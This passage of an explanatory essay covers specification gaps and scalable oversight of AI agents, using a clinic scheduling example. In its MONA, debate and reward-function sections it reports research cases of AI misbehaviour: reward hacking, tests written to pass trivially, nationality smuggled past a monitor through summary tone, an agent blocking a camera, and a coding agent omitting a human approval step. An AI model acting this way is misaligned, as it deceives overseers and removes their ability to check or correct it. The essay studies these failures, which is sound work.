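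The third predictor might break the law. Meyer counts relevant laws and common business practices as implicit parts of every contract, so the predictor's builder could breach the contract without violating a written clause. The predictor would still pass the manager's test, which only compares two totals with two limits.

The manager could add a clause that the shares in the last two columns may differ by no more than five percentage points. That would exclude the second and third predictors, but it would still allow one that puts most of the waiting on parents of young children or on people who work shifts. The manager can write clauses to protect only the groups they have thought of. Specifying everything would not solve the problem, because a specification that left the builder no choices would be about as detailed as the program itself and no easier to read.

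### Why specifications stay incomplete

Economists and legal scholars have studied the same problem in agreements between people. Ideally, an agreement would be a "complete contingent contract", which fixes what each party gets for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why real contracts fall short of this. A seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits exceptions that the parties probably intend. The seller wouldn't have to deliver if a hurricane had destroyed the crop, and the buyer wouldn't have to pay for rotten peas.

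They give several reasons for such gaps. People can't think of every situation, and describing the ones they do think of takes effort. Some conditions can't be stated unambiguously or proved in court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a third party settle disputes. People may also keep quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal something they want to hide.

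Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find most of the same reasons behind faulty reward functions, the scoring rules that developers use to train some AI systems. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. They conclude that such mistakes are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them. The people who write a module's specification face the same limits, even though a specification is not a reward function. The clinic's manager may fail to imagine patients who can't read their reminders, or may deliberately leave the double-booking threshold open until there is a month of data and then forget to set it.

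Incomplete contracts between people mostly work because people fill in the gaps from custom and law. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. They conjecture that reliable AI systems will need some way to consult human norms, as the worker does.

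A current AI agent, trained on human writing, would probably also walk around the vase. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give harder versions of the example. The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people need urgently, or the vase might be sacred to those same people. Shared norms fill the gaps where people agree, but people often disagree about value-laden choices. For example, no custom determines how many minutes of patients' waiting are worth an hour of a doctor's time.

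Economists ask who should decide matters that a contract does not cover. One standard result is that this authority should go to the party whose decisions on those matters most affect the joint outcome. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe a distinction by Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to make one's choice happen. The clinic's manager has formal authority over the double-booking threshold, but the builder has real authority until the manager learns that the threshold exists.

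Writing more clauses can even make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Holmström and Milgrom on jobs that combine easily measured tasks with ones that are harder to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Likewise, if the clinic demands the highest possible accuracy from its predictor, an agent may start using patients' languages because it raises the score slightly. A looser target would leave room for aims that nobody can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that "task components may not be modular", meaning that improving them one at a time may not improve the whole.

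Some gaps in a specification appear only during building. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, argued that the two have to develop together, although many software engineers at the time held that a team should finish the specification first. The available technology may not be able to do what the specification requires, and an implementation may suggest features that nobody had thought to request. At the clinic, the text-message provider might turn out not to support one of the languages in the specification. Or the builder may notice that the same messages could let patients cancel, which would reduce missed appointments and so the need to double-book.

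In *OSFOUNDRY*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a complete operating system from a specification of about 8,000 lines, and it passed all 70 of its functional tests. The specification states what each module may assume about the others and what it guarantees to them. A separate plan lists each task's goals and "non-goals", the things it should not attempt. When a test or review reveals a mismatch between specification and code, the agents may revise either one. This is sensible engineering, and the revisions also incorporate developers' feedback. But an overseer's approval of the first version of a specification does not extend to later versions, and if an agent resolves a mismatch by changing the specification, later checks will not detect it.

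### The Specification Gap

A specification is also meant to keep separate builders' work compatible. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measured how well AI agents' work fits together as their shared specification becomes less detailed. The March 2026 experiment used 51 Python programming tasks. Each task was to write a class, a unit of code that bundles data with the functions that use it.

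In the split condition, two agents each wrote half of a class's functions without communicating. Chacón Sartori told one always to store data in lists and the other always to use dictionaries, which look items up by a key. Code that expects a list usually fails when it gets a dictionary. Neither agent saw the part of the class that sets up the data. For comparison, a single agent with no such instruction wrote the whole class and did see that part.

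The specification had four levels of detail. The two fullest levels named the data structures, with phrases such as "add to the job_listings list". The third gave only a general description, such as "Publish positions", and the fourth gave only the functions' names and inputs. A program then ran existing tests on each finished class.

| What the agents could read | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
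|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Signatures only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Performance fell with less detailed specifications whether or not the work was divided, and dividing the work lowered performance by about 30 to 35 percentage points at every level of detail. These results came from Claude Sonnet 4. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed a similar pattern over three runs, with a gap of 25 to 39 points.

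Chacón Sartori then tried to repair the damage by having a third agent merge the code that two agents had written from signatures only. Across 53 tasks, simply joining the two halves passed no tests. A merging agent that also had only the signatures passed 52.7%. It did no better when given a report of the conflicts between the halves, although most of the conflicts flagged in code written from signatures were real. With the full specification, the merging agent passed 88.9%, about the same as a single agent working alone. Adding the conflict report to the full specification lowered the result to 82.3%.

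Chacón Sartori's explanation is that knowing two builders disagree is useless without knowing which is right. That seems correct, and it applies to human overseers too. But the experiment does not show that the divided work was useful. The merging agent had two drafts and the full specification, yet did no better than one agent did from the start, so the drafts may have contributed little.

The size of the gap also depends on how Chacón Sartori set up the experiment. He assigned the functions alternately to the two agents, so both had to deal with the same stored data. Parnas would have put that storage in its own module, and dividing the work that way might have made the gap much smaller. The paired agents also ran on a setting that makes output more random. Most importantly, he planted the conflicting habits. Chacón Sartori argues that the planting does not explain the gap, because splitting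 the work still left a gap of 15.7 points when both agents could see how the class set up its data. But those agents still had their planted habits, so we can't tell from that version what happens without them. He expects the size of the effect to change with other models and less artificial habits.

The experiment measures compatibility, not values. If one module uses a list where another expects a dictionary, the program fails a test and somebody finds out. A double-booking threshold that favours doctors over patients causes no such failure, because only one builder chooses it and the rest of the system accepts any number. No test suite contains the right threshold. Restoring the full specification worked because it already named the right data structure, but nobody at the clinic has written down the equivalent for waiting times.

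One finding that does carry over is that both agents tended to use a list when the specification named one, even the agent instructed to prefer dictionaries. Writing a choice down therefore set a goal for the agents, in that it changed what they built. It did not do so reliably, since even with full descriptions the pairs failed more than 40% of the tests.

### Contract-first decomposition

One possible response to unclear specifications is to delegate only work that somebody can check exactly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes this as a binding rule called "contract-first decomposition". If a piece of work is too subjective, costly or complex to verify precisely, the delegator divides it further before handing it out, and repeats this until each piece suits an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.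 The need for a check therefore determines the boundaries between pieces. The paper offers the rule as part of a framework and reports no trial of it.

The rule makes sense for work that is complex or hard to check. A manager who can't verify a whole booking system may still be able to verify that reminders go out two days before each appointment. Mathematicians similarly check long proofs one step at a time, and a proof is valid if every step is valid.

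Subjective aims are different. Suppose the delegator divides "treats patients well" into three checkable requirements: nobody waits more than half an hour, every reminder is in the patient's language, and staff answer complaints within two days. A clinic could meet all three by rushing patients through five-minute appointments. In general, dividing an aim G into requirements c₁ to cₙ helps only if meeting them all guarantees G:

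c₁ and c₂ and … and cₙ ⇒ G.

Someone has to judge whether this holds. If anyone could establish it precisely, the list of requirements would have been a precise test of G from the beginning. So division can make an aim easier to check, but it can't make a subjective aim objective. When the aim is subjective, the rule either never stops, because each piece is as subjective as the last, or stops when the delegator has replaced the aim with something checkable. Choosing that replacement is itself a value judgment, and in a system of AI agents an orchestrator may be the one making it.

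Tomašev and colleagues provide for human judgement. They rate tasks by how subjective success is, and for highly subjective ones, such as designing "a compelling logo", they call for a "Human-as-Value-Specifier" who gives feedback over several rounds. Under their framework, the delegator should also mark which parts of a project need a person. People may still disagree about subjective work even with precise scoring guides, so the framework includes panels of human experts or AI agents to settle disputes.

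These provisions handle subjective aims better than further division does, but they depend on somebody recognising that a task is subjective. That is easy with a logo, but "Choose a threshold between 0 and 1 that minimises doctors' idle time" looks ideal for automatic checking, so a delegator following the rule would hand it out without asking anyone. The dispute panels have a similar weakness, because the framework treats a task as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period, and a manager who hasn't noticed the threshold will not challenge it.

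Asking a person about everything isn't the solution either. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many verification requests start approving them without much thought, and suggest demanding more human attention only where a task is critical or uncertain. The double-booking threshold could still go unreviewed under this rule, as it could under the architects' similar one.

### What developers now write down

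Many developers already write specifications for AI agents. In "spec-driven development", they prepare a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before an agent writes any code. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) reports that the practice barely existed before 2025 and now appears in more than 70,000 public code repositories. Popular tools supply templates, but a developer can fill in every heading and still leave important assumptions unstated.

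Claudino and colleagues scored the documents of 114 open-source projects on ten qualities, seven of them from an international standard for software requirements. From the best examples they derived 40 practices, and a majority of the 15 practitioners they interviewed endorsed every one. Among other things, the practices ask developers to:

- give measurable limits, such as results "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices";
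- state what the work excludes, and what should happen when something fails;
- define how someone will check each requirement and when the work counts as finished;
- keep required behaviour separate from decisions about how to build it;
- mark unresolved decisions with a label such as "needs clarification".

One practitioner's team writes "must" and never "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Another practitioner said that if developers don't state their priorities, the agent is "making a decision even if I don't".

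In the third of projects with the highest specification scores, 11.8% of changes were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third, and the code was about 15% less complex for its length. Bug density hardly differed between the two groups. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors per project, against 3 in the bottom third. Claudino and colleagues raise the possibility that larger teams simply have more time to write specifications.

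The label for unresolved decisions is probably the most valuable of these practices for an overseer, because it shows a person the choice before any code exists. But it works only when the developer or agent realises that there is a decision to make. None of the ten qualities concerns whose interests a requirement serves, and two of them could help to hide a value judgement. One is that each requirement should contain a single obligation. The clinic's specification might then have one requirement to limit doctors' idle time and another to limit patients' waiting, both clear and testable, but no rule for which takes priority when the clinic can't meet both. The other is that the specification should leave out design decisions, so the double-booking threshold would probably end up in the technical plan, which the manager may never open.

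A specification can state priorities if its format has a place for them. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a formal contract for AI agents that covers inputs, outputs, permitted tools, budgets, deadlines, success criteria and conditions for stopping. Each success criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met reach a chosen threshold. Suppose the clinic sets the threshold at 0.6 and gives a weight of 0.6 to keeping doctors' idle time under half an hour a day and 0.4 to keeping every patient's wait under half an hour. An agent can then fulfil the contract while ignoring patients' waits. That may be a bad contract, but the manager can see what is wrong with it by reading three numbers. If the same priorities were only in the scheduler's code, the manager would have to infer them from how long patients waited.

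Somebody still has to read what the developers and agents write. One practitioner in Claudino and colleagues' study doubted the value of documents that trace every requirement to its code, since "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created". A list of unresolved decisions is at least short. The clinic's list might contain only the question of how long a patient may wait to save an hour of a doctor's time.

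## Checking small pieces instead of the whole

A manager who has only one question to settle can give it proper attention. Some AI safety researchers have tried to make all supervision work this way, by dividing a task until a person can judge each piece without understanding the rest. Their argument for division goes further than the engineers' because it covers how an AI system reaches its results as well as what it delivers.

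### Factored cognition

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, called this idea "factored cognition". In a 2018 talk, Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller described how it would work with people. Someone receives a question in a "workspace", a page with room for notes, and may answer it or send subquestions to other people, who can do the same. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, and each person has perhaps 15 minutes. Nobody works on the problem long enough to develop a private plan over several weeks.

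Suppose the clinic is deciding whether to double-book the ten o'clock slot on Tuesday. One helper estimates the chance that the patient won't come, another how long people would wait if both patients came, and another how much of the doctor's time an empty slot would waste. To combine the three answers, the person who asked has to decide how much waiting is acceptable to save an hour of the doctor's time. The scheduler's builder could otherwise have hidden that choice in a threshold.

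Stuhlmüller argues that this approach favors safety because a bad outcome could arise only through "a sequence of human-endorsed reasoning steps". He calls this a better starting point than other methods, but far from a guarantee. He also describes a kind of problem that may be hard to divide into small pieces. For example, a student solving an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook relies on concepts built up over the earlier exercises, and a stranger with 15 minutes has none of them.

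### Iterated amplification

A large tree of human helpers would be impossibly expensive. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training an AI system to replace it. Four processes run in parallel:

1. A person, H, takes a question, puts a few subquestions to the current AI system, X, and combines X's answers into an answer to the original question.
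2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers.
3. H′ and X together answer many more questions in the same way.
4. X learns to produce those answers directly, without the subquestions.

At first X answers at random and the person does all the work. Once X can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer itself. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the model first imitates a person doing small tasks, then a person with helpers, then deeper and deeper trees of helpers. If each question is split into three subquestions, a tree ten levels deep has 59,049 questions at the bottom.

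X has no outside score that defines a good answer. Christiano and colleagues place the goal in how the person combines subanswers, which they say usually involves value judgments as well as facts. This would suit an overseer well if a person did the combining, but H′ does it in most of the training. The overseer's priorities are therefore preserved only if H′ predicts them correctly on questions that no person has seen.

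Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The resulting system learned nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, while the other system needed tens of millions of answers. But a hand-written program divided the questions, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment did not test whether people can divide real work. They also point out that the finished system discards the tree of smaller questions and may solve problems in a completely different way. In that case, people would have approved the steps that produced the training data, but not necessarily the steps the system takes.

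### Supervising the process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, argues more generally for supervising how a system works rather than only its results. Developers of an "outcome-based" system adjust all its parts together until the final results score well. In a "process-based" system, people understand each step and judge it by how well it does its own job. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare a process-based system to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

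Checking small pieces has two advantages. It can be used when outcomes arrive too late to learn from, as in forecasting the effects of a policy over 30 years. It can also limit unwanted optimisation, because a system rewarded for outcomes may learn to do anything that raises its score, including corrupting the measurement. If the clinic trained its whole booking system to minimise complaints, the system might learn to make complaining difficult, whereas a predictor trained only to estimate missed appointments would not be rewarded for doing so.

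Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that training all the parts together almost always improves performance on any single measure, but that the parts gradually lose their separate meanings. For example, if the clinic tuned its predictor and scheduler jointly to fill the calendar, the predictor's output could stop being a probability and become whatever number makes the scheduler book more patients. That number would still lie between 0 and 1 and arrive within a second, as the interface requires.

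They hope that a process-based system would reject such changes because they make a component's role unclear. One reader replied that the people running the system would be under strong pressure to allow the changes. Another comment on Ought's post suggested that scarce human supervision might do more good if people used it to specify the outcome better. The first objection shows that someone has to keep the steps meaningful after people approve them, but neither objection defeats the argument.

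The researcher Eric Drexler proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", which is closer to an ordinary modular project. It would organise AI as many services with bounded tasks instead of one agent with a broad goal. Stuhlmüller and Byun put this between their two categories, because each service has a clear role but its developers train it on outcomes. Changing the complaints procedure would be outside a bounded scheduler's task, but within that task the scheduler can still pursue a score in ways nobody has examined.

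The case for dividing a project into modules is that people can reliably check small pieces and that the pieces that pass their checks add up to the goal. Either claim can be true of a project when the other is false.

### A relay of programmers

From September to November 2018, Ought tested whether people could solve problems in short, separate turns. Programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes with the notes and code so far, then handed the puzzle to someone new to it. A single programmer would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

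The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. The average of 72 minutes per puzzle was long enough for one person to have solved many of them. Ought judged the relay less efficient than one person working alone, but warned that it had not compared the two rigorously and that players might improve with practice. Fifteen of the puzzles also had chains of five people or fewer.

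One chain of 41 players failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that no player found in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. Players made the most progress when the previous player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This fits the theory of modules, since the test for primes had a clear interface, which the rest of the puzzle often lacked.

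### Whether a shared goal is enough

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that anyone who had worked in a company should have expected the relay to fail the way it did. He wrote that most people in bureaucracies honestly try to help but still divide intellectual work badly, because good coordination and good interfaces are scarce.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, replied that economists' explanations of waste in organisations depend on people having different interests. If everyone in those models wanted the same thing, most of the waste would disappear, so copies of one AI system might avoid it. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups where about 20 people broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought lack of information was at least as important as conflict. Another participant supported him with the example of housemates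 who trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating covid precautions. They replaced the negotiations with a charge for each unit of risk, so everyone could see how much their plans would burden the others. Wei Dai agreed that prices carry information, but maintained that conflicting interests make coordination harder.

Other participants pointed to what large organisations achieve. One observed that almost all the companies from the startup programme Y Combinator that sold or went public for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success often leads to hiring, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. His question was whether a hundred people can do more than one when each handles only a small, simple piece. Companies don't work that way, so their success is weak evidence for factored cognition. It is better evidence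 for modules of the usual size, whose builders may work on them for months.

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote one of the studies below, pointed out that an organisation has to teach its procedures to every employee, while developers who use copies of one model need to work out a good procedure only once. Wentworth agreed and said people should then test this advantage directly.

The exchange relies heavily on anecdotes, but Wentworth is right that a shared goal doesn't supply missing information. The builders of the clinic's predictor and its reminder service could both want shorter waits without either knowing that the timing of reminders changes who turns up. The shared goal Wei Dai describes removes a different danger, that one of them would know this and keep quiet.

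### Judging arguments one step at a time

By 2019 Ought had moved from dividing the work to dividing its evaluation. In its tests, a judge had to answer a question about a music review but could read at most 650 characters of it. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each one started a new contest in which another judge chose between the experts' answers. Quotations from the review were always genuine.

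Ought (2020) published detailed results from a simpler version based on film reviews. An expert wrote a true or false claim about a review and supported it with subclaims and quotations. A second expert chose quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Judges who saw the top step estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, which checked whether the subclaims together supported it. An argument passed only if every step passed.

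Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, 10 of the true claims and only one of the false ones passed under the best settings. However, Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and the result was sensitive to them. Under another plausible setting, only 60% of the claims that passed were true.

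In a closer analysis, Ought found nine false claims that had passed, and in eight of them the judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the political statement, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the missing evidence, because a quotation from the review can't show what the review leaves out.

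A manager checking the clinic's modules would face the same difficulty. The specifications for the predictor, scheduler, reminders and report could all be sensible, and the manager could not tell from any one of them that none limits how long patients wait.

### Approving steps without rewarding outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way of training AI agents that puts some of the case for supervising steps into practice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by reward, each action gets credit for the rewards that follow later, so at step i the agent learns to maximise

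rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's judgment:

rᵢ + aᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the overseer's advance estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

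In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its code did badly on better tests that the model hadn't seen. When trained with MONA, the model received the same feedback, but its code scored lower on its own tests and higher on the better ones.

The second experiment closely resembles a project split into two modules, with checks on what passes between them. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the right decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time.

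The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and almost never triggered the monitor. It conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the summary included praise for her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions. If the clinic trained its predictor and scheduler together, the risk figures could similarly encode which patients need an interpreter, even though every figure would pass inspection.

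A third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then scored with both, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging the plan rather than its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcome of the loan task after a fixed second model had finished it, the first model again learned to pass on nationality. MONA also prevents an agent from learning excellent strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for AI systems from early 2025.

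More importantly for modular projects, MONA does nothing to prevent a bad choice made in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. The double-booking threshold is a single number set in one step, and if the overseer approves it without noticing whom it affects, MONA trains the agent to choose it again.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

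Even when people can judge every step, they may not be able to check enough of them. In "debate", a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers and narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller claims until a human judge can settle one. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried the method with human debaters on physics questions and found a serious weakness, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

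A dishonest debater argues for many subclaims that would support the wrong answer, each with about a 50% chance of being true. Some will be false, but neither debater knows which, so the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. An honest debater defending a long, complicated argument faces the same accusation, so the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the opponent can't tell which without information about the factors, and no published method finds those quickly on an ordinary computer.

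Random checks don't help much with such arguments. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the overseer checks 20 at random, they have a 2% chance of finding it. Writing out every step for people to read may not be possible either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can judge may be vastly longer than the AI's own reasoning. Barnes and Christiano think the problem may limit iterated amplification as well.

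*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI system, Alice, divides her answer into subclaims, and another, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob was. Suppose one of her ten subclaims is false and neither system can tell which, so Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about one. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

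Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if each claim has only a few subclaims, Bob can on average avoid losing to a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does. They corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. An honest Alice can win only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The method therefore rejects some correct arguments that aren't stable.

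### When a few checks are enough

The follow-up paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to calculate how many checks an argument needs. In its example, a claim is true if most published papers on a topic support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support do not support it. Anyone who checks one of those papers at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error, and ten checks would find one about 94% of the time. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could overturn it, so someone would have to check all 50 to be sure.

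Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the first case. If Bob chooses well among the subclaims of a false claim, he finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. When the argument has d levels of subclaims, he reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels, 99 subclaims to each claim and ρ = 4, that minimum is one in 64, so about 300 tries would find an error among the 970,299 claims at the bottom 99% of the time. In their version of debate, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive, and both systems do best by being honest on every question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better unless it assumes something about how human judgments work.

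These are mathematical results about idealised debaters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), another theoretical paper, lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models need as few human judgments as its theory predicts.

By this calculation, sampling helps little in many modular projects. If a project with 40 modules meets its goal only when all 40 are sound, and one is bad, a random check finds the bad module one time in 40, so ρ is 40 and sampling saves nothing. This is often true of privacy, because one module that leaks patients' records defeats the purpose of protecting them in the others. Sampling works better for reminders. If the clinic is content for 90% of them to arrive, the manager can learn a lot from a small sample.

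Li and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees at the start on a rule for combining the answers to the subclaims, such as a majority vote, and that the rule gives the right overall answer whenever those answers are right. Their proofs therefore cover only how to check the answers to the subclaims. A majority vote may be a reasonable rule for published papers, but choosing a rule for "treats patients well" is itself a value judgment, as it was in contract-first decomposition.

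## Value-laden choices made inside modules

A manager who approves a rule for combining the parts of a goal at least knows the rule exists. But builders make many smaller choices that nobody outside the module sees. The value-laden ones rarely look like moral questions, and in the clinic's code they look like settings, data cleaning and unfinished work.

### Five kinds of hidden choice

A threshold sets the level at which a quantity triggers an action. Examples are the double-booking threshold and the number of minutes after which the software records a late patient as absent.

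A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something harder to measure. The predictor might treat past absences as a sign of unreliability, although some of the absent patients had received reminders in a language they couldn't read. The management report might treat a doctor's seemingly idle minutes as waste, although the doctor spends some of them writing up notes.

A default is the value a system uses when nobody has chosen one. Defaults mostly affect the people the system has the least information about. For example, a new patient gets a default risk figure, and a patient with no recorded language gets reminders in English.

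If the builder excludes everyone with fewer than three past appointments, the predictor's measured accuracy may improve, but nobody will find out how it treats newcomers.

When time or money runs out, builders also drop the work they consider secondary, which could easily include phone calls to patients who can't receive text messages.

Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) give real examples in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*. They had Claude Code move 12 features of a company's software for running shopping malls to a newer programming language, with one instruction per feature and no human help. Alves, who maintains the old software, had listed 331 business rules and database operations in it. The agent failed to carry over 100 of them. It left something out in 94 cases and wrote faulty code in the other six.

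Some of the omissions were filters, such as one that kept invalid records out of a list of brands. Another was a safeguard that stopped users from deleting certain standard codes. The most serious omission was an approval step for purchase requests. In the old software, a client could require senior staff to approve each request, which stayed pending until they responded to an email. The new version created the request without sending the email or waiting for approval. The agent left out this human check even though the code for it was among the files it had to work from.

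The agent left out rules and operations even though it had no deadline. Its sessions took about five minutes on average, and it was free to keep refining its work. It preserved 92% of the rules and operations in the simplest features but 47% in the two most complex. These omissions may not have been choices, since the agent seems to have overlooked rules that the old code did not state explicitly. But the effect on a manager whose approval the software no longer requires is the same either way.

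### Inductive risk

Philosophers have debated since the 1950s whether a technical expert can avoid choices of this kind. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. The scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
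4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

The last step requires a value judgment. In Rudner's example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever has to act weigh the possible errors. Jeffrey pointed out that one hypothesis may be relevant to many decisions. Whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus matters more if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals, and the laboratory may not know which group will receive it.

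Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey denied this, and he seems right that being 70% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. But judgments also enter before anyone calculates a probability. Heather Douglas gave an example in 2000 from research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers years apart disagreed about which ones showed cancer, so anyone who reported a cancer rate first had to decide how to classify the borderline slides.

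The clinic's architecture already follows Jeffrey's advice, since the predictor reports a probability and leaves the decision to the scheduler. The scheduler's builder, rather than the predictor's, must therefore weigh doctors' time against patients' waiting, and may have no more authority to do so. Unlike a laboratory, which can publish a probability and stop there, the scheduler has to either double-book a slot or leave it alone.

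The predictor's builder also has to decide how to count borderline cases such as late arrivals. Suppose a patient has missed two of their last 20 appointments and arrived more than 15 minutes late for another four. The patient's absence rate is 10% if late arrivals count as attendance and 30% if they count as absence. If the threshold for double-booking is 25%, the builder's choice determines whether the patient shares a slot.

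### What a threshold of 0.25 implies

The threshold has an exact meaning in terms of the two errors. Let p be the probability that the first patient stays away, C_idle the cost of an empty slot, and C_wait the cost of making someone wait because both patients came. Double-booking saves C_idle with probability p and costs C_wait with probability 1 − p, so it pays when

p × C_idle > (1 − p) × C_wait,

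which is the same as

p > C_wait / (C_wait + C_idle).

The second patient may also fail to turn up. If that happens independently of the first patient, it shrinks both sides of the inequality by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't change.

Anyone who knows the threshold t can work backwards to the ratio of costs, because C_idle / C_wait = (1 − t) / t.

| Double-booking threshold | An empty slot counts as this many waits |
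|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | one third |

A threshold of 0.25 treats an empty slot as three times as bad as a patient's wait. Nobody at the clinic wrote that ratio down. The builder may have picked 0.25 because it filled the calendar well in a test, or because it is a round number. Either way, the scheduler will behave as if someone had chosen the ratio.

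Even this figure depends on what counts as one wait. If two patients arrive for the ten o'clock slot, the second patient and four later ones might each wait an extra 20 minutes. C_wait then covers five people's waits, and a threshold of 0.25 makes an empty slot as bad as 15 individual waits. The same threshold is therefore much harsher on patients when the day is busy.

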